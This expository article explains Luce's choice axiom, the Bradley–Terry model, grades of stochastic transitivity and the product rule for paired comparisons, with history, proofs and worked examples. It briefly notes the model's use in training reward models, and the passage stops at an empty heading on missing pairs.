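# Luce's choice axiom, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model and the product rule for paired comparisons

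## Choice probabilities, odds and the Bradley–Terry formula

The Bradley–Terry model is a statistical model of comparisons between two things at a time, such as two players in a chess game or two wines at a tasting. Each thing gets one positive number, its strength, and the probability that it beats a rival is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Luce's choice axiom, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, applies to choices from any number of options. Roughly, it requires that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. For pairs it leads to the same formula, so many writers call the model the Bradley–Terry–Luce model.

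Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, list uses from journal citations and animal behaviour to university rankings and the choice of fonts. The formula now also supplies the usual training loss (the quantity that training minimises) for reward models, the networks that give each answer from a language model a single score. Developers fit those scores to people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and in doing so apply the formula's assumptions about choice to the people judging.

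### Why a choice gets a probability

Someone asked which of two handwriting specimens is better may give a different answer a week later. Thurstone started from this inconsistency in his 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He argued that the impression a specimen makes on an observer fluctuates, so the same observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions. An investigator therefore learns little from a single judgement and needs the proportion of the observer's judgements that put the first specimen above the second.

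A proportion can also come from many people. Thurstone extended his law from one observer who judges each pair many times to a group in which everybody judges each pair once. He was less sure of this step, but thought it safe as long as prejudices for or against particular features did not split the group. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, shows that a group proportion can hide how individuals choose. If 60% of choices favour A over B, everyone may choose A with probability 0.6, or 60% of people may always choose A and the rest always choose B.

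Researchers use both readings. According to He and Natenzon's *Moderate Utility* (2023), the probability represents the share of a population that prefers one option in econometric studies of demand, and the variability of one person's choices in psychology and experimental economics. The definitions and algebra that follow fit either reading, but what the probabilities mean for any particular person depends on which reading is used.

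A *choice set* consists of the options on offer on one occasion, from which the person picks exactly one. The *choice probability* p(a; S) is the long-run proportion of choices from the set S in which the person picks a. For pairs, p(a,b) is short for p(a; {a,b}), the probability of choosing a when only a and b are on offer. Since the person must pick one of the two, p(a,b) + p(b,a) = 1.

*Positivity* is the condition that no choice probability from a set of two or more options is 0 or 1. It excludes some ordinary choices. In an example from the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, retold by He and Natenzon, a consumer compares a bundle of goods with a slightly improved version of the same bundle. One would expect the consumer to choose the improved bundle with probability 1. Data alone can rarely show that a probability is exactly 1, though, because an option with a true probability of 0.95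 still wins all of twenty comparisons about 36% of the time.

### Odds, log-odds and kinds of scale

The *odds* of a over b are p(a,b)/p(b,a). The odds are 2 if a wins two comparisons in three, and 4 if it wins four in five. Positivity ensures that the denominator is not zero. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, and they have the advantage of being symmetric around 0. An even contest has log-odds of 0, and swapping the two options only changes the sign. For example, odds of 4 become log-odds of about 1.39, and odds of 1/4 become about −1.39.

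Strengths are a kind of measurement, and the conclusions we can draw from a measurement depend on how much of it is convention. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains that length in inches and length in centimetres are equally legitimate. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the changes that turn one legitimate version into another. On an *ordinal* scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order counts, and any change that preserves the order is allowed. An *interval* scale, such as the Celsius scale, has an arbitrary zero and unit, so differences can be compared but ratios cannot. For example, 90°F is twice 45°F, but in Celsius the same temperatures are 32.2° and 7.2°, and the first is more than four times the second. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* also uses temperature to make this point. On a *ratio* scale, only the unit is arbitrary. The only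 change allowed is multiplication by a positive constant, so "twice as long" is true in inches if it is true in centimetres.

### The formula in strengths and in scores

Write v(a) for the strength of option a. The Bradley–Terry formula is

p(a,b) = v(a) / (v(a) + v(b)).

The same formula gives p(b,a) = v(b)/(v(a) + v(b)). Dividing p(a,b) by p(b,a) cancels the shared denominator and leaves v(a)/v(b), so the odds of a over b are the ratio of their strengths. Multiplying every strength by ten doesn't change these ratios or the probabilities, so a strength of 4 means nothing until someone fixes the unit. If the model holds, "a is twice as strong as b" means that the odds of a beating b are 2 to 1.

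The second form uses *scores*, the logarithms of the strengths. Put s(a) = ln v(a). Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by v(a) gives 1/(1 + v(b)/v(a)), and since v(b)/v(a) is the exponential of s(b) − s(a),

p(a,b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(a) − s(b)))).

The function 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the *logistic function*, an S-shaped curve that climbs from near 0 to near 1 and passes through 1/2 at x = 0. A score lead of 1 gives a probability of about 0.73, a lead of 2 about 0.88 and a lead of 3 about 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, which equals the log-odds.

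Adding the same constant to every score leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every strength by the same number. Doubling every score squares the strengths, so an option that had won two comparisons in three would now win four in five. The zero of the score scale is therefore arbitrary, but its unit is fixed. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes Bradley and Terry's advice to base any discussion of differences on the logarithms of the strengths, which lie on a linear scale.

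The example used from here on has three options, a, b and c, with strengths 4, 2 and 1 and therefore scores of about 1.39, 0.69 and 0.

| Pair | Probability that the first wins | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 4/6 = 2/3 | 2 | 0.69 |
| b against c | 2/3 | 2 | 0.69 |
| a against c | 4/5 | 4 | 1.39 |

We would expect a to win about 200 of 300 comparisons with b and about 240 of 300 comparisons with c. The odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b multiplied by the odds of b over c. The corresponding log-odds add, but the probabilities neither multiply nor add in this way.

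The formula does not allow ties, so the model needs an extension when judges may answer "no preference". The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Paired comparison model* describes one by Rao and Kupper, who multiply the rival's strength in the denominator by a number θ of at least 1. This number represents a threshold below which the judge notices no difference, and the remaining probability goes to ties. With θ = 1.5, option a in the example beats b with probability 4/(4 + 3) = 4/7 and loses with probability 2/(2 + 6) = 1/4, which leaves 5/28, or about 18%, for "no preference". When θ = 1, the probability of a tie is zero and the model reduces to the original formula.

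### Three grades of transitivity

Ordinary preferences are transitive when anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. Once choices have probabilities, the idea splits into three conditions of increasing strictness. All three start from the same premise, that p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both at least 1/2, and they differ in what must then be true of p(a,c):

- *weak stochastic transitivity*: p(a,c) is at least 1/2;
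- *moderate stochastic transitivity*: p(a,c) is at least the smaller of p(a,b) and p(b,c);
- *strong stochastic transitivity*: p(a,c) is at least the larger of the two.

If p(a,b) = 0.6 and p(b,c) = 0.8, the lower limits for p(a,c) are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 under weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity, respectively. He and Natenzon use a slightly stricter version of the moderate condition, in which p(a,c) must exceed the smaller of p(a,b) and p(b,c) unless all three probabilities are equal, but they note that no finite set of data could distinguish the two versions.

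Weak transitivity is very permissive. Even if a beats b and b beats c 95% of the time each, it allows a to beat c only 51% of the time. He and Natenzon compare the grades of transitivity by counting how many orderings of the probabilities each one allows. Suppose that a is the favourite against b and c, that b is the favourite against c, and that p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(a,c) all differ. These three probabilities can be ordered by size in six ways. Weak transitivity allows all six, moderate transitivity allows four, and strong transitivity allows only the two in which p(a,c) is the largest. With five options, moderate transitivity allows fewer than one in seventeen of the orderings that weak transitivity allows.

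The grades also differ in how accurately the probabilities can be estimated. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that under strong transitivity the worst-case estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number n of options grows. The moderate and weak grades are too loose for any such guarantee.

Real proportions can meet the moderate limit but not the strong one. Si cites a snack experiment in which subjects chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. The last figure is above the moderate limit of 58% but far below the strong limit of 84%. The subjects need not have been inconsistent. Si shows that a population in which everyone has a fixed ranking can produce exactly these shares: 58% rank KitKat first and fruit snacks last, 39% rank fruit snacks first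 (23% with KitKat second and 16% with M&M's second), and 3% rank KitKat first, fruit snacks second and M&M's third.

A mixed population can violate even weak stochastic transitivity. Suppose one third of people rank the options a, b, c, another third b, c, a, and the last third c, a, b. Then a beats b with probability 2/3 and b beats c with probability 2/3, but a beats c with probability 1/3. This is Condorcet's voting paradox of 1785, stated in terms of choice probabilities.

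Bradley–Terry probabilities always satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. If a's score is at least b's and b's is at least c's, the gap between a and c is at least as wide as the gap between a and b or between b and c. The logistic function increases with the gap, so p(a,c) is at least as large as both p(a,b) and p(b,c). In the running example, strong transitivity requires p(a,c) to be at least 2/3, and the formula gives 4/5.

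### From chess tournaments to the choice axiom

The formula first appeared in a paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo, a mathematician better known for set theory. Glickman dates the paper to 1928, though some later authors cite it as 1929. An English translation, *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001), opens with the usual tournament of the day, in which each player met every other equally often and the number of games won settled the ranking. Zermelo wanted a method for tournaments without equal numbers of meetings. He chose the strengths that made the actual results most probable under the formula, a method now called maximum likelihood estimation. In *Introductory note to 1928*, Glickman finds it interesting that Zermelo simply asserted the formula. Since the results fix the strengths only up to a common multiplier, Zermelo made them add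 up to 1 in the theory and to 100 in his worked example, the New York tournament of 1924. Its winner, Emanuel Lasker, also a mathematician, wrote to Zermelo in 1929 to express his appreciation.

Thurstone's 1927 law came from psychology and used the normal curve, whereas Zermelo's formula uses the logistic curve. Neither man's work led to much for about 25 years. In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered Zermelo's formula and treated it so thoroughly that it was named after them. Arpad Elo's chess rating system is based on the same model. The United States adopted his system in the early 1960s, and the World Chess Federation did so about ten years later. Elo may not have known of Zermelo's paper either.

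The earliest citation of Zermelo that Glickman could find in the literature on paired comparisons is in *On the Marking of Chess-Players*, a short 1955 article by the statistician I. J. Good. Good wanted a marking system that was simple to apply but had some theory behind it, and he had the British Chess Federation's grading scheme in mind. According to Hamilton and colleagues, he derived the formula from a rule about odds. Luce's 1959 book also started from a principle, but one about choices from sets of any size, with the formula for pairs as the case of two options.

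## How the choice axiom yields strengths on a ratio scale

Luce introduced his axiom by observing that people often choose in stages. A diner may settle on fish first and then pick one of the fish dishes. Luce accepted that intermediate groupings probably affect the final choice in complicated decisions. But as Hamilton and colleagues summarise his argument, the groupings should not affect the final choice in a simple two-stage decision. The diner should be equally likely to end up with trout whether the first step narrows the menu to fish or to light dishes.

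To state this exactly, let T be a choice set and S a part of it. Write p(S; T) for the probability that the choice from T falls somewhere in S, which is the sum of p(b; T) over all the options b in S. The axiom of 1959 has two parts:

- *multiplication*: if T contains no pair in which the person always chooses the same option, then p(a; T) = p(a; S) × p(S; T) for every a in S;
- *deletion*: if T contains an option x that the person never chooses over some other option in T, then x has probability zero in T, and removing it leaves the probabilities of all the other options unchanged.

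The deletion part never applies under positivity. An earlier version, from 1957, consisted of the multiplication rule alone, with no exception for choices made with certainty. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, point out that the two versions coincide under positivity. They differ when some probabilities are zero.

Dividing the multiplication rule by p(S; T) gives p(a; S) = p(a; T)/p(S; T), the usual formula for a conditional probability. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice*, trace the connection to the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, who in 1955 made conditional probabilities the foundation of probability theory. The axiom is a substantive claim about behaviour, because choosing from S and choosing from T are different occasions, and no law of probability relates the probabilities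 in one to those in the other. It holds if a person's choices from the short menu S have the same proportions as their choices from the long menu T, excluding the occasions when they picked something outside S.

A group can violate the axiom even if every member is consistent. In a population that Si constructed, everyone has a fixed ranking of three snacks. Offered all three, 61% would take KitKat, 39% fruit snacks and nobody M&M's. The axiom therefore predicts that nobody would choose M&M's over KitKat if those were the only two options, but the 16% who rank fruit snacks first and M&M's second would. Yang and Brandenburger place mixtures of consistent choosers in a hierarchy, in which the mixtures that satisfy the multiplication rule are a strict subset of all such mixtures.

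### Constant odds

When all choice probabilities are positive, the axiom is equivalent to *independence from irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), the condition that the ratio of two options' choice probabilities is the same in every choice set that contains both.

Start with the axiom, and let a and b both belong to S. Then

p(a; T) = p(a; S) × p(S; T) and p(b; T) = p(b; S) × p(S; T).

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels p(S; T), so the ratio of a's choice probability to b's is the same in T as in S. Now let S be the pair {a,b}. The ratio in every larger set T that contains this pair then equals the odds p(a,b)/p(b,a).

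The multiplication rule also follows from IIA. If the ratios between the probabilities of options in S are the same in T as in S, then every option's probability must change by the same factor k, so p(b; T) = k × p(b; S) for each b in S. Summing over all the options in S gives p(S; T) on the left and k on the right, because the probabilities within S add up to 1. So k = p(S; T), and substituting this into the equation for a gives the multiplication rule.

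The ratio form of IIA is undefined when a denominator is zero. Yang and Brandenburger avoid this by cross-multiplying, which gives p(a; S) × p(b; T) = p(b; S) × p(a; T). They require this equation to hold for groups of options as well as single ones. Replacing b with the whole of S then gives the multiplication rule, p(a; S) × p(S; T) = p(a; T), because p(S; S) is 1. The cross-multiplied form is equivalent to the multiplication rule even when some probabilities are zero.

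### Taking strengths from the full set

The strengths come almost for free. Let T now be the set of all the options under study, pick any positive number k, and define

v(a) = k × p(a; T).

The axiom gives p(a; S) = p(a; T)/p(S; T) for any smaller set S. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by k shows that the person chooses a from S with probability v(a) divided by the sum of the strengths in S. This is the *Luce rule*, which economists call the multinomial logit and computer scientists call the softmax. When S contains only a and b, it becomes v(a)/(v(a) + v(b)), the Bradley–Terry formula.

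Conversely, choices that follow the Luce rule satisfy the axiom. Under the rule, p(a; S) is v(a) divided by the sum of the strengths in S, and p(S; T) is that sum divided by the sum of the strengths in T. Multiplying the two cancels the sum for S and leaves v(a) divided by the sum for T, which is p(a; T), as the axiom requires.

Could some quite different set of strengths fit the same choices? Suppose v and w both do. Both must reproduce the choices from the full set, so for every a,

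v(a) / (sum of all v) = p(a; T) = w(a) / (sum of all w).

Then v(a) is w(a) times a number that does not depend on a, the sum of all v divided by the sum of all w. The two sets of strengths differ only by a common multiplier, so the scale is a ratio scale.

This construction needs a finite set of all the options, but such a set may not exist, or nobody may ever have offered it. An alternative is to pick one option r as the reference, give it strength 1, and set every other option's strength to its odds against r. These strengths give the right ratio between a and b because, under IIA, each option's odds against r are the same in every set that contains both. In the set {a,b,r}, dividing a's odds against r by b's gives the odds of a against b, and under IIA these are also the same in every set containing a and b.

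In the running example, a, b and c have strengths 4, 2 and 1. The table shows the effects of removing c and of adding a new option d with strength 7.

| On offer | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | – |
| a and b | 2/3 | 1/3 | – | – |
| a, b, c and d | 2/7 | 1/7 | 1/14 | 1/2 |

The probability of choosing a or b from the three options is 6/7, and the probability of choosing a when only a and b are offered is 2/3. Their product is 4/7, the probability of choosing a from all three, as the multiplication rule requires. In 700 choices from all three, we would expect 400 for a, 200 for b and 100 for c. Excluding the 100 choices of c leaves 400 to 200, the same odds of 2 to 1 as when only a and b are offered. When c is removed, its probability of 1/7 is divided between a and b in proportion to their strengths, so a gains 2/21 and b gains 1/21. Adding d halves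 the probabilities of a, b and c, whatever d is like and whichever of the three it most resembles. Debreu criticized this feature in 1960.

### What "twice as strong" means

For pairs, "a is twice as strong as b" means the odds of choosing a over b are 2 to 1. Under the choice axiom, those odds hold in any larger set that contains both. Sums of strengths are also meaningful. In the example, a's strength exceeds the combined strength of b and c, so the person picks a more than half the time when all three are on offer.

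The choices fix the odds of picking a over b, but it is only a convention of Luce's formula that the ratio of strengths equals those odds instead of, say, their square. If we squared every strength and took the square root of each strength in the formula, the predictions would be the same, but a would be "four times" b instead of twice. So a ratio of two doesn't mean that a is twice as good as b, or that the person likes it twice as much.

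Comparing strengths between people raises a similar problem, because each person's strengths have their own multiplier. If Ann's strengths for three wines are 4, 2 and 1 and Ben's are 40, 20 and 10, they choose with the same probabilities, and we cannot conclude from Ben's larger numbers that he enjoys wine more. Suppose instead that Ben's strengths are 16, 4 and 1. His odds of choosing the first wine over the second are then 4 to 1, while Ann's are 2 to 1. Changing the multipliers would not remove this difference, but the difference shows only that Ben's choices are less variable. He may care more about the difference between the wines or be better at telling them apart.

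Even for one person, the strengths share a single multiplier only if chains of overlapping choice sets connect all the options. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, consider data from three choice sets: {a,b}, {c,d} and {c,d,e}. No chain of overlapping sets connects a or b to c, d or e. An analyst could multiply the strengths of a and b by ten, leave those of c, d and e unchanged, and fit the data just as well, so with these data the claim that a is three times as strong as c is meaningless.

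### Luce's IIA and Arrow's

Kenneth Arrow's theory of voting has a condition with the same name. For rules that combine voters' rankings into one group ranking, it requires the group's ranking of a and b to depend only on how each voter ranks a against b. Arrow's condition is about what happens when voters' opinions change but the candidates don't, whereas Luce's is about the same chooser, who can be a single person, facing different sets of options.

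A points system shows the difference. Five voters each give two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three of them rank the candidates a, b, c, and the other two rank them b, c, a. Then b beats a by 7 points to 6. If those two voters now move a above c, a gets 8 points and beats b, although no voter has changed how they rank a against b. The system therefore violates Arrow's condition, even though the example involves no probabilities and no candidate enters or leaves the race.

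Luce nevertheless described his axiom in 1977 as a "natural probabilistic formulation" of Arrow's principle. Ray had written in 1973 that the axiom belonged in a different category because it dealt with probabilistic choices. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues quote both and side with Luce, but by Arrow's principle they mean a requirement on a single chooser that Arrow used in papers of 1948 and 1959, not his voting condition. It requires that if a smaller set still contains some of the options a person might choose from a larger set, then those are exactly the options the person might choose from the smaller one. They prove that anyone who obeys the 1957 multiplication rule meets this requirement, provided that "might choose" means "chooses with positive probability".

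### Options that nobody chooses

Positive strengths can never produce a probability of zero, yet Horan, in *Extended Luce Rules*, notes that data on anything from shopping to international trade almost always include options that nobody chose. Allowing a strength of zero does not solve the problem. In *General Luce Model*, Echenique and Saito (2017) give the example of Alice, who usually prefers wine to beer and beer to soda. She sometimes chooses beer over wine and soda over beer, but she never chooses soda over wine. Soda's strength would therefore have to be zero, but then she could never choose it over beer.

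Alice also breaks the multiplication rule of 1957. Suppose the rule held when all three drinks are on offer. She never takes soda over wine, so the rule gives soda probability zero. The rule also makes soda's probability the product of her probability of choosing soda over beer and her probability of choosing either soda or beer from the three. The first factor is positive, so the second must be zero, which means she never takes beer from the three. But since soda has probability zero, she always chooses wine or beer, and the rule gives beer the same positive probability as when only those two are on offer, which is a contradiction.

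The 1957 rule does allow some zero probabilities. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that a person obeys it exactly when the options fall into tiers, the person always chooses from the highest tier available, and the Luce rule governs choices within each tier. Alice does not fit, because wine would have to share a tier with beer, and beer with soda, but not wine with soda. If we read the tiers as levels of value, the strengths only break ties between equally good options. They might reflect past experience or mental associations, which is another reason not to read "twice as strong" as "twice as good".

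The 1959 version of the axiom can accommodate Alice because it suspends multiplication when the choice set contains a pair in which one option is always chosen, and deletes the other option instead. Suppose she always chooses wine over soda, but chooses wine over beer 80% of the time and beer over soda 80% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1 in both of the last two cases, so the strengths of wine, beer and soda would be 16, 4 and 1. Under the Luce rule alone, she would choose soda over wine once in 17 choices, or about 6% of the time. Deletion reduces that to zero, and when all three drinks are on offer, soda drops out and she chooses wine 80% of the time and beer 20%.

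Some of Luce's early critics thought this treatment of zeros was artificial. Luce's own theorem did not fully answer them, since it gave strengths for choice sets without certain pairs but no formula for the rest. Horan completes the theorem. Luce had two conditions besides the axiom. One is a weakened form of strong stochastic transitivity that applies only when one of the choices is certain. The other requires a chain of uncertain choices to link the two options in every certain pair, as beer links soda to wine, with each step going to an option at least as strong. Horan proves that a person meets all three conditions exactly when they behave as if they first discard some options, each only in favor of a stronger one, and then apply the Luce rule to the rest. The same strengths therefore govern both stages, which makes the discarding look much less ad hoc.

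The discarding stage resembles a phenomenon Luce studied in 1956. One more grain of sugar makes no noticeable difference to a cup of coffee, but enough grains do, so "tastes the same as" is not transitive. Similarly, wine does not rule out beer and beer does not rule out soda, yet wine rules out soda. Horan's *Stochastic semi-orders* (2021) develops this into a general model that combines Luce's theory of just noticeable differences with the choice axiom.

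Echenique and Saito use a threshold: a person discards an option if the strongest option available is more than a fixed number of times as strong. Suppose that number is 10, wine is 4 times as strong as beer, and beer is 4 times as strong as soda. Wine then eliminates soda, because it is 16 times as strong, but wine doesn't eliminate beer and beer doesn't eliminate soda. In a looser version of their model, one option can dominate another for reasons unrelated to strength.

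In the loosest version, the first stage can discard anything. Ahumada and Ülkü (2018), in *Luce rule with limited consideration*, apply the Luce rule to a "consideration set", the part of the menu that the person takes seriously, and place no restriction on how that set is formed. According to Rodrigues-Neto, Ryan and Taylor, in *A stricter canon*, Echenique and Saito arrived at the same model independently. A single condition on odds around cycles, related to the product rule for pairs, characterises the model. With so few restrictions, the model can fit very strange behaviour. For example, it fits someone who always takes wine over beer, but always takes beer once soda is also available, because the first stage may leave only one option each time, and the strengths then explain none of the choices. For the first stage to count as an explanation, it needs the threshold or some other restriction.

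Choice probabilities of zero can also break up the ratio scale. If Alice always chose wine when it was available, her choices would show that she prefers wine to beer but not by how much, so wine could have any strength relative to beer. Echenique and Saito recover a single common multiplier only by assuming that chains of uncertain choices connect every pair. Horan suggests that small samples can miss rare choices, so some zeros in the data may not be true zero probabilities.

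### When only pairs are on offer

The axiom compares a choice set with its subsets, so an investigator can test it only with data on both. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm give an example in which the data cover {a,b,c}, {a,d}, {b,d} and {c,d}. None of the pairs is a subset of {a,b,c}, so the axiom rules out nothing, but the Luce rule still restricts the data. If a beats d two times in three and b beats d half the time, the rule implies that a is twice as strong as b, so a cannot be chosen less often than b from {a,b,c}.

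The choice axiom places no constraint on the probabilities when every choice is between two options. The only subsets of {a,b} that contain a are {a} and {a,b}, and for both of them the multiplication rule just sets p(a,b) equal to itself times 1. Any set of pair probabilities therefore satisfies the axiom, including that of Condorcet's voters, among whom a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 2/3. No strengths can reproduce those probabilities, because a would have to be twice as strong as b, b twice as strong as c, and c twice as strong as a. Reward models usually learn from comparisons of two answers at a time, so their developers cannot use the choice axiom to check whether the Bradley–Terry formula fits. They need a condition on the pair probabilities themselves, which is the product rule.

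## The product rule: odds around every cycle multiply to one

Suppose someone makes three independent comparisons: a with b, b with c, and a with c. There are eight possible sets of results. Six of them put the options in order, and the other two are cycles. Either a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, or a beats c, c beats b and b beats a. The *product rule* requires the two cycles to be equally probable for any three options:

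p(a,b) × p(b,c) × p(c,a) = p(a,c) × p(c,b) × p(b,a).

In the running example, with strengths 4, 2 and 1, the left side is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5 and the right side is 4/5 × 1/3 × 1/3. Both equal 4/45. The rule allows cycles and excludes only what Alós-Ferrer and Mihm call systematic violations of transitivity, where one direction of the cycle is more likely than the other. If the three options are equally strong, for example, each direction has probability 1/8, so the results are circular a quarter of the time and the rule still holds.

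The equation appears without a name in Luce's 1959 book. *Cycle conditions for "Luce rationality"* (Rodrigues-Neto, Ryan and Taylor, 2025) traces the name "product rule" to a 1960 work by Estes. Luce and Suppes proved in 1965 that positive pair probabilities satisfy the rule exactly when they fit the Bradley–Terry formula.

### Odds that multiply and log-odds that cancel

Dividing both sides of the equation by p(b,a) × p(c,b) × p(c,a) turns it into a statement about odds:

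[p(a,b)/p(b,a)] × [p(b,c)/p(c,b)] = p(a,c)/p(c,a).

The odds of a over c are the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. Good derived the Bradley–Terry formula from this rule in 1955. Hamilton and colleagues motivate it with sports teams. If one team is more likely to beat Kent than to beat Leeds, we would expect any other team to find Kent the easier opponent too, and multiplying odds is perhaps the simplest way to guarantee this.

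Hamilton and colleagues also report an argument that Jech gave in 1983 for teams that have never met. Suppose we can compare a with c only through b. We count a as the winner if a beats b and b beats c, count c as the winner if c beats b and b beats a, and otherwise reserve judgement. If the odds are 2 to 1 for a against b and for b against c, then a wins with probability 4/9, c wins with probability 1/9, and we reserve judgement with probability 4/9. When we do pick a winner, the odds for a are therefore 4 to 1, the product of the two separate odds. Jech thought this was the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, a claim Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". We can use the argument to work out indirect odds, but we have to assume that a direct match between a and c would have the same odds, and for some teams it may not.

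Taking logarithms gives the third form, in which the log-odds of a over b, of b over c and of c over a sum to zero, just as the climbs and descents cancel on a walk that ends where it began. Hamilton and colleagues mention that the condition is also called "arbitrage free", which suggests currency trading. If nobody can profit by changing euros into dollars, dollars into yen and yen back into euros, the three exchange rates multiply to one, as the odds do here.

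### Why the rule is equivalent to the formula

If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, the odds around the cycle are

v(a)/v(b) × v(b)/v(c) × v(c)/v(a).

Every strength appears once on top and once underneath, so the product is 1. The same cancellation works for a cycle of any length.

For the converse we have only the pair probabilities and must construct the strengths. Georgakopoulos and Tyros (2016), in *The Bradley-Terry condition is L1-testable*, give a short proof. As in the previous section, pick a reference option r, set v(r) = 1 and let every other option's strength be its odds against r, so that v(a) = p(a,r)/p(r,a). Positivity ensures that these numbers are positive and finite. The formula now holds by construction for every pair that includes r. For any other pair a and b, the product rule applied to a, r and b gives

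odds of a over b = (odds of a over r) × (odds of r over b) = v(a) × 1/v(b).

The odds are the ratio of the strengths, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. This derivation uses the product rule where the one in the previous section used IIA.

Good's derivation, as Hamilton and colleagues present it, assumes that each option already has a number summarising its strength and that the odds are a smooth function of the two options' numbers. Calculus then shows that the log-odds must be a difference between two scores. The proof with a reference option needs neither assumption. Positivity and the product rule therefore imply that a single number per option is enough to predict the probability of every pairwise choice.

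### A violation

Suppose p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(a,c) all equal 2/3. These probabilities rank the options a, b, c and satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity, but they violate the product rule. The cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a has probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27, while the reverse cycle has probability 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/27. No strengths can fit these probabilities, because if a is twice as strong as b, and b is twice as strong as c, then a should beat c with odds of 4 to 1, but the odds are only 2 to 1.

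The rule would hold if p(a,c) rose to 4/5, or if either p(a,b) or p(b,c) fell to 1/2. Georgakopoulos and Tyros measure a triple's *discrepancy* by the largest of these three changes, which is 1/6 here. For Condorcet's voters, whose 2/3 majorities are cyclic, the two cycles have probabilities 8/27 and 1/27, and the discrepancy is 7/15.

The failure can also be spread evenly over the three comparisons. All three log-odds in the example are 0.69, so the sum around the cycle is 0.69 + 0.69 − 0.69 = 0.69 instead of zero. Subtracting a third of this, 0.23, from each step of the cycle leaves log-odds of 0.46 for a over b, 0.46 for b over c and 0.92 for a over c. Since 0.46 + 0.46 = 0.92, scores of 0.92, 0.46 and 0 for a, b and c can produce them. The original log-odds are the sum of a part that comes from these scores and a part that adds 0.23 to each step of the cycle. Singh and Davidov (2024),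 in *The analysis of paired comparison data in the presence of cyclicality*, develop this split for comparisons with a numerical margin and note that it carries over to data that record only who won. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) uses it to extend the Bradley–Terry model to options that do not obey the product rule.

### Kolmogorov's criterion

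Probability theorists know the product rule as Kolmogorov's criterion, which dates from 1936 and concerns *Markov chains*, random processes in which the next step depends only on the present position. In one such chain, a walker stands on one of the options and at each step picks a rival at random, compares the two, and moves to the rival if it wins. The chain is *reversible* if, in the long run, the walker moves from a to b as often as from b to a, for every pair of options. By Kolmogorov's criterion, the chain is reversible exactly when the probabilities of the steps around every cycle have the same product in both directions, which for this walker is the product rule.

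With strengths 4, 2 and 1, the walker spends 4/7 of the time on a, 2/7 on b and 1/7 on c. These are also the Luce rule's choice probabilities when all three are on offer. A move from a to b happens in 4/7 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/21 of all steps, where the 1/2 is the chance of picking b as the rival. A move from b to a happens in 2/7 × 1/2 × 2/3 of all steps, which is also 2/21. If p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(a,c) were all 2/3, the walker would spend half the time on a, 3/10 on b and 1/5 on c. It would then go from c to b to a and back to c more often than the other way round.

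### Counting the restrictions

With n options there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and without the product rule each pair's probability could be any number between 0 and 1. The strengths have only n−1 free values, because their common multiplier is arbitrary. The number of independent restrictions is the difference,

n(n−1)/2 − (n−1) = (n−1)(n−2)/2.

That makes one restriction for three options, three for four and 36 for ten.

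Ten options form 120 triples, but most of their product-rule equations are redundant. The proof above used only the triples that contain the reference option r, and there are (n−1)(n−2)/2 of those, or 36 for ten options. Any option can serve as r, so checking all the triples that contain one option is enough to check the rest. With four options, a, b, c and d, the options can be drawn as the corners of a triangular pyramid and the comparisons as its edges. If we add up the log-odds around the three faces that meet at a, going clockwise around each as seen from outside, every edge that touches a is counted once in each direction and cancels. This leaves only the edges of the fourth face, bcd, so if the sums around the first three faces are zero, the sum around the fourth is too. Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues calculate that a fraction (n−3)/n of the equations is redundant, which is half of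 them for six options.

The choice of reference option affects how many failures a check finds. Suppose ten options fit the formula except that one probability, p(b,c), is wrong. The rule then fails in the eight triples that contain both b and c. Checking the 36 triples that contain a finds only one of these failures, while checking the 36 that contain b finds all eight. The number of failing triples is therefore a poor guide to how many probabilities are wrong.

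A small random sample of triples can be enough to test the rule on a large set of options. Georgakopoulos and Tyros prove that the average change needed to make the pair probabilities fit the formula is no larger than the average discrepancy of the triples. So if the average change needed is more than 0.05, at least 5% of triples must violate the rule. A random sample of 22 triples will then contain a violation at least two times in three, whether there are a hundred options or a million. This assumes that the investigator can look up exact probabilities. Observed proportions almost never satisfy the rule exactly, so real data need a statistical test.

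When the product rule is only slightly violated, strengths can still approximate the pair probabilities closely. Georgakopoulos and Tyros show that if the probabilities of the two cycles differ by a factor of at most 1.1 in every triple containing r, then strengths defined by odds against r reproduce every pair probability to within the same factor.

### When some pairs are missing

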